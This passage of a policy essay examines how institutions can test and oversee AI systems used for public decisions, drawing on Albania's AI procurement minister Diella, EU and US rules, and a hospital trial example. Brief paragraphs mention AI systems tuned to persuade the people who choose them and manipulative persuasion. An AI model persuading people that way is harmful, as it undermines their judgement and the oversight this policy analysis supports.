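One reply to the objection is that a single AI system can repeat the same error everywhere. If officials in 1,000 benefit offices each reject 5 per cent of valid claims for different reasons, an applicant wrongly rejected by one would probably succeed with another. If one system that also rejects 5 per cent of valid claims replaced them all, the number of errors would stay the same, but the same applicants would be rejected at every office. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan,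 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than the method each firm would otherwise use.

Using copies of one AI system in many offices also has advantages. One correction fixes every copy at once, whereas retraining 1,000 officials takes years and works on only some of them. A test too expensive to run on one official becomes affordable when 1,000 offices share the cost. Copying is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence about a widely used system than about any one employee, but it doesn't show that the employee is better.

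Developers can also optimise a system to win over the people who choose it, and an honest developer can do this unintentionally by tuning on customers' reactions. Political parties pick candidates from a field, coach them and test their slogans, but they can't produce a thousand versions of a candidate, keep the one that voters like best and start again from there. Nor can they field a candidate who talks to every voter at once in 300-word messages. The study of expert persuaders suggests that the difference in persuasive power is already measurable.

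Human appointees also start with limited powers, can lose their jobs or licences, and leave behind colleagues who remember how they performed. The objection is right that none of this proves they are competent, but it does limit the damage an incompetent person who seems capable can do before someone notices. An institution can limit an AI system in the same way by starting it on small decisions and keeping the means to remove it.

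### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, an AI assistant that had begun as a chatbot that January, would become minister for public procurement. The ministerial title suggested great authority. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella was to assess each bid for a government contract independently, and Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption".

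A year later, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), an EFE news agency report in ABC Color, described the project as in development, with no named person legally responsible for it. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) relays findings by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project about the state agency that built Diella, where prosecutors accused senior officials of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. As of August 2026, nobody had been indicted, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

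By October 2026 Albania's Constitutional Court had rejected a challenge by 39 opposition members of parliament. ATV's *Пропао покушај разрјешења албанске АИ министарке* reports that the court found it had no jurisdiction on the grounds they had raised, and did not rule on whether the appointment was constitutional. The court did say that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. In Estlund's terms, the court declined to treat Diella as a boss, and the powers and responsibility remain with people whatever the decree calls it.

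On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised procurement. Diella introduced it in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). The announced tasks were more modest than the title of minister suggests. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would keep a virtual file on each business so that bidders no longer had to gather paperwork. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that the process will be "manually auditable", so that losing bidders can check every page.

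That last promise is valuable, but an audit trail records what a system did without showing whether it was right. Before giving either system a say over contracts, Albania could test both on old tenders, including ones that courts have found to be rigged, and count how many rigged bids they pass and how many honest ones they flag. It could then run them alongside officials on new tenders, without letting them affect decisions, and have outside examiners study the cases where the systems and officials disagree. Neither account by Albeu mentions such tests.

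The best argument for Diella is that the alternative is so poor. If officials have been selling contracts, a mediocre system might do better than they did, and it can't take bribes. But the people who set its criteria and control its data still can, so Goldman's question about interests applies to them. The allegations against the agency make that question more pressing.

### What the rules require

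Many rules on automated decisions ask for a person somewhere in the process, and fewer ask for evidence that the process works.

| Rule | Evidence of performance | Human involvement | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Testing and declared accuracy | Oversight by trained people | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | None | None | Since February 2025 |
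| EU data protection law, Article 22 | None | A right to human intervention | Since May 2018 |
| US federal agencies, high-impact AI | Testing before use | Oversight and appeals | Agencies had until April 2026 |
| US advertising law | A reasonable basis for the seller's claims | None | In force |
| New York City Local Law 144 | A yearly bias audit, with no test of accuracy | None | Enforced since July 2023 |

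Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone. It gives the person a right to human intervention in many of the cases it allows, but it doesn't require the software to be accurate. Companies could once hope to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign off on the software's output. But in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The court looked at how much weight people gave the output, which is also the sensible way to decide how much authority a system has.

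The EU AI Act goes further for uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit and access to public benefits. Before sale, a provider must test the system against measures chosen in advance, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. The system must let a person override or stop it, and the people overseeing it must be able to stay aware of automation bias. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, and for most of the listed uses the provider assesses its own compliance. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new start dates for these duties as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. The list doesn't include awarding public contracts, so a system like Diella could fall outside these duties even in a member state.

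The Act's ban on manipulation already applies. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban is poorly suited to the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Someone who reads 37 plausible claims in 15 minutes may well be misled, but a regulator would struggle to identify which technique was deceptive or what harm followed.

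In the United States, the White House budget office issued two memoranda in April 2025, one on how federal agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. The first applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use in a way that reflects expected real-world results, then monitor it, train its operators and offer people an appeal. If the seller won't let the agency inspect the model, the agency has to test it from the outside, for example by sending it queries. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, so the protection depends partly on how often officers grant waivers. The second memorandum directs agencies to include in their contracts the right to monitor and evaluate the AI's performance.

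A legally required audit is evidence of an AI system's competence only if the auditor measures competence. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of software that helps to choose whom to hire or promote. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The law doesn't require anyone to check whether the chosen candidates do the job well, so a tool that picked candidates at random would usually pass. Compliance has also been patchy. Wright and colleagues (2024) found published audits from 18 of 391 employers, although the law gives employers some discretion over whether their software is covered. California's law on the most powerful models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part. These assessments concern danger more than competence, and the law doesn't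 require developers to hire an auditor.

### The cost of waiting for proof

Testing delays the use of a system that might help. Suppose a group of hospitals is considering a program that would either find 10 extra cancers a month or miss 10 a month that doctors would have found. A conclusive trial would take the first six months of the program's five years of use.

| Policy | Net cancers found in five years, if the program is 70% likely to be good | If it is 95% likely to be good |
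|---|---|---|
| Use it everywhere now, with no trial | 240 | 540 |
| Wait six months for a trial, then use it only if it is good | 378 | 513 |
| Use it in a random half of hospitals for six months, then everywhere or nowhere | 390 | 540 |

If the program has a 70 per cent chance of success, the hospitals gain a great deal by waiting, because the trial saves them from years of using a bad program. At 95 per cent, waiting means that 27 fewer cancers are found on average. Starting in half the hospitals does better than waiting in both cases, and at 95 per cent it does as well as immediate use. The example favours trials because it assumes that a bad program would otherwise stay in use for five years. The case for testing first is weaker if the program's failures would show within weeks, and stronger if they would never show, as when patients recover or die for reasons nobody traces.

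Trials like this are feasible. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening in which AI decided whether one radiologist or two should read each scan. The AI arm found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading work. The researchers also had to wait two years after each woman's scan to learn whether the AI arm had missed cancers that appeared between screenings. They began recruiting in 2021 and published that result in 2026. These cancers were no more common in the AI arm (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76).

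Most AI products stay on the market for less than five years. An agency that required a five-year trial for every new version would always be testing something obsolete, and small developers might not be able to pay for it. A full trial makes most sense where errors are serious and slow to appear, and where the results are likely to apply to later versions. For a system that drafts letters for a person to edit, the buyer could learn most of what matters from a few weeks of use with accurate records of the corrections.
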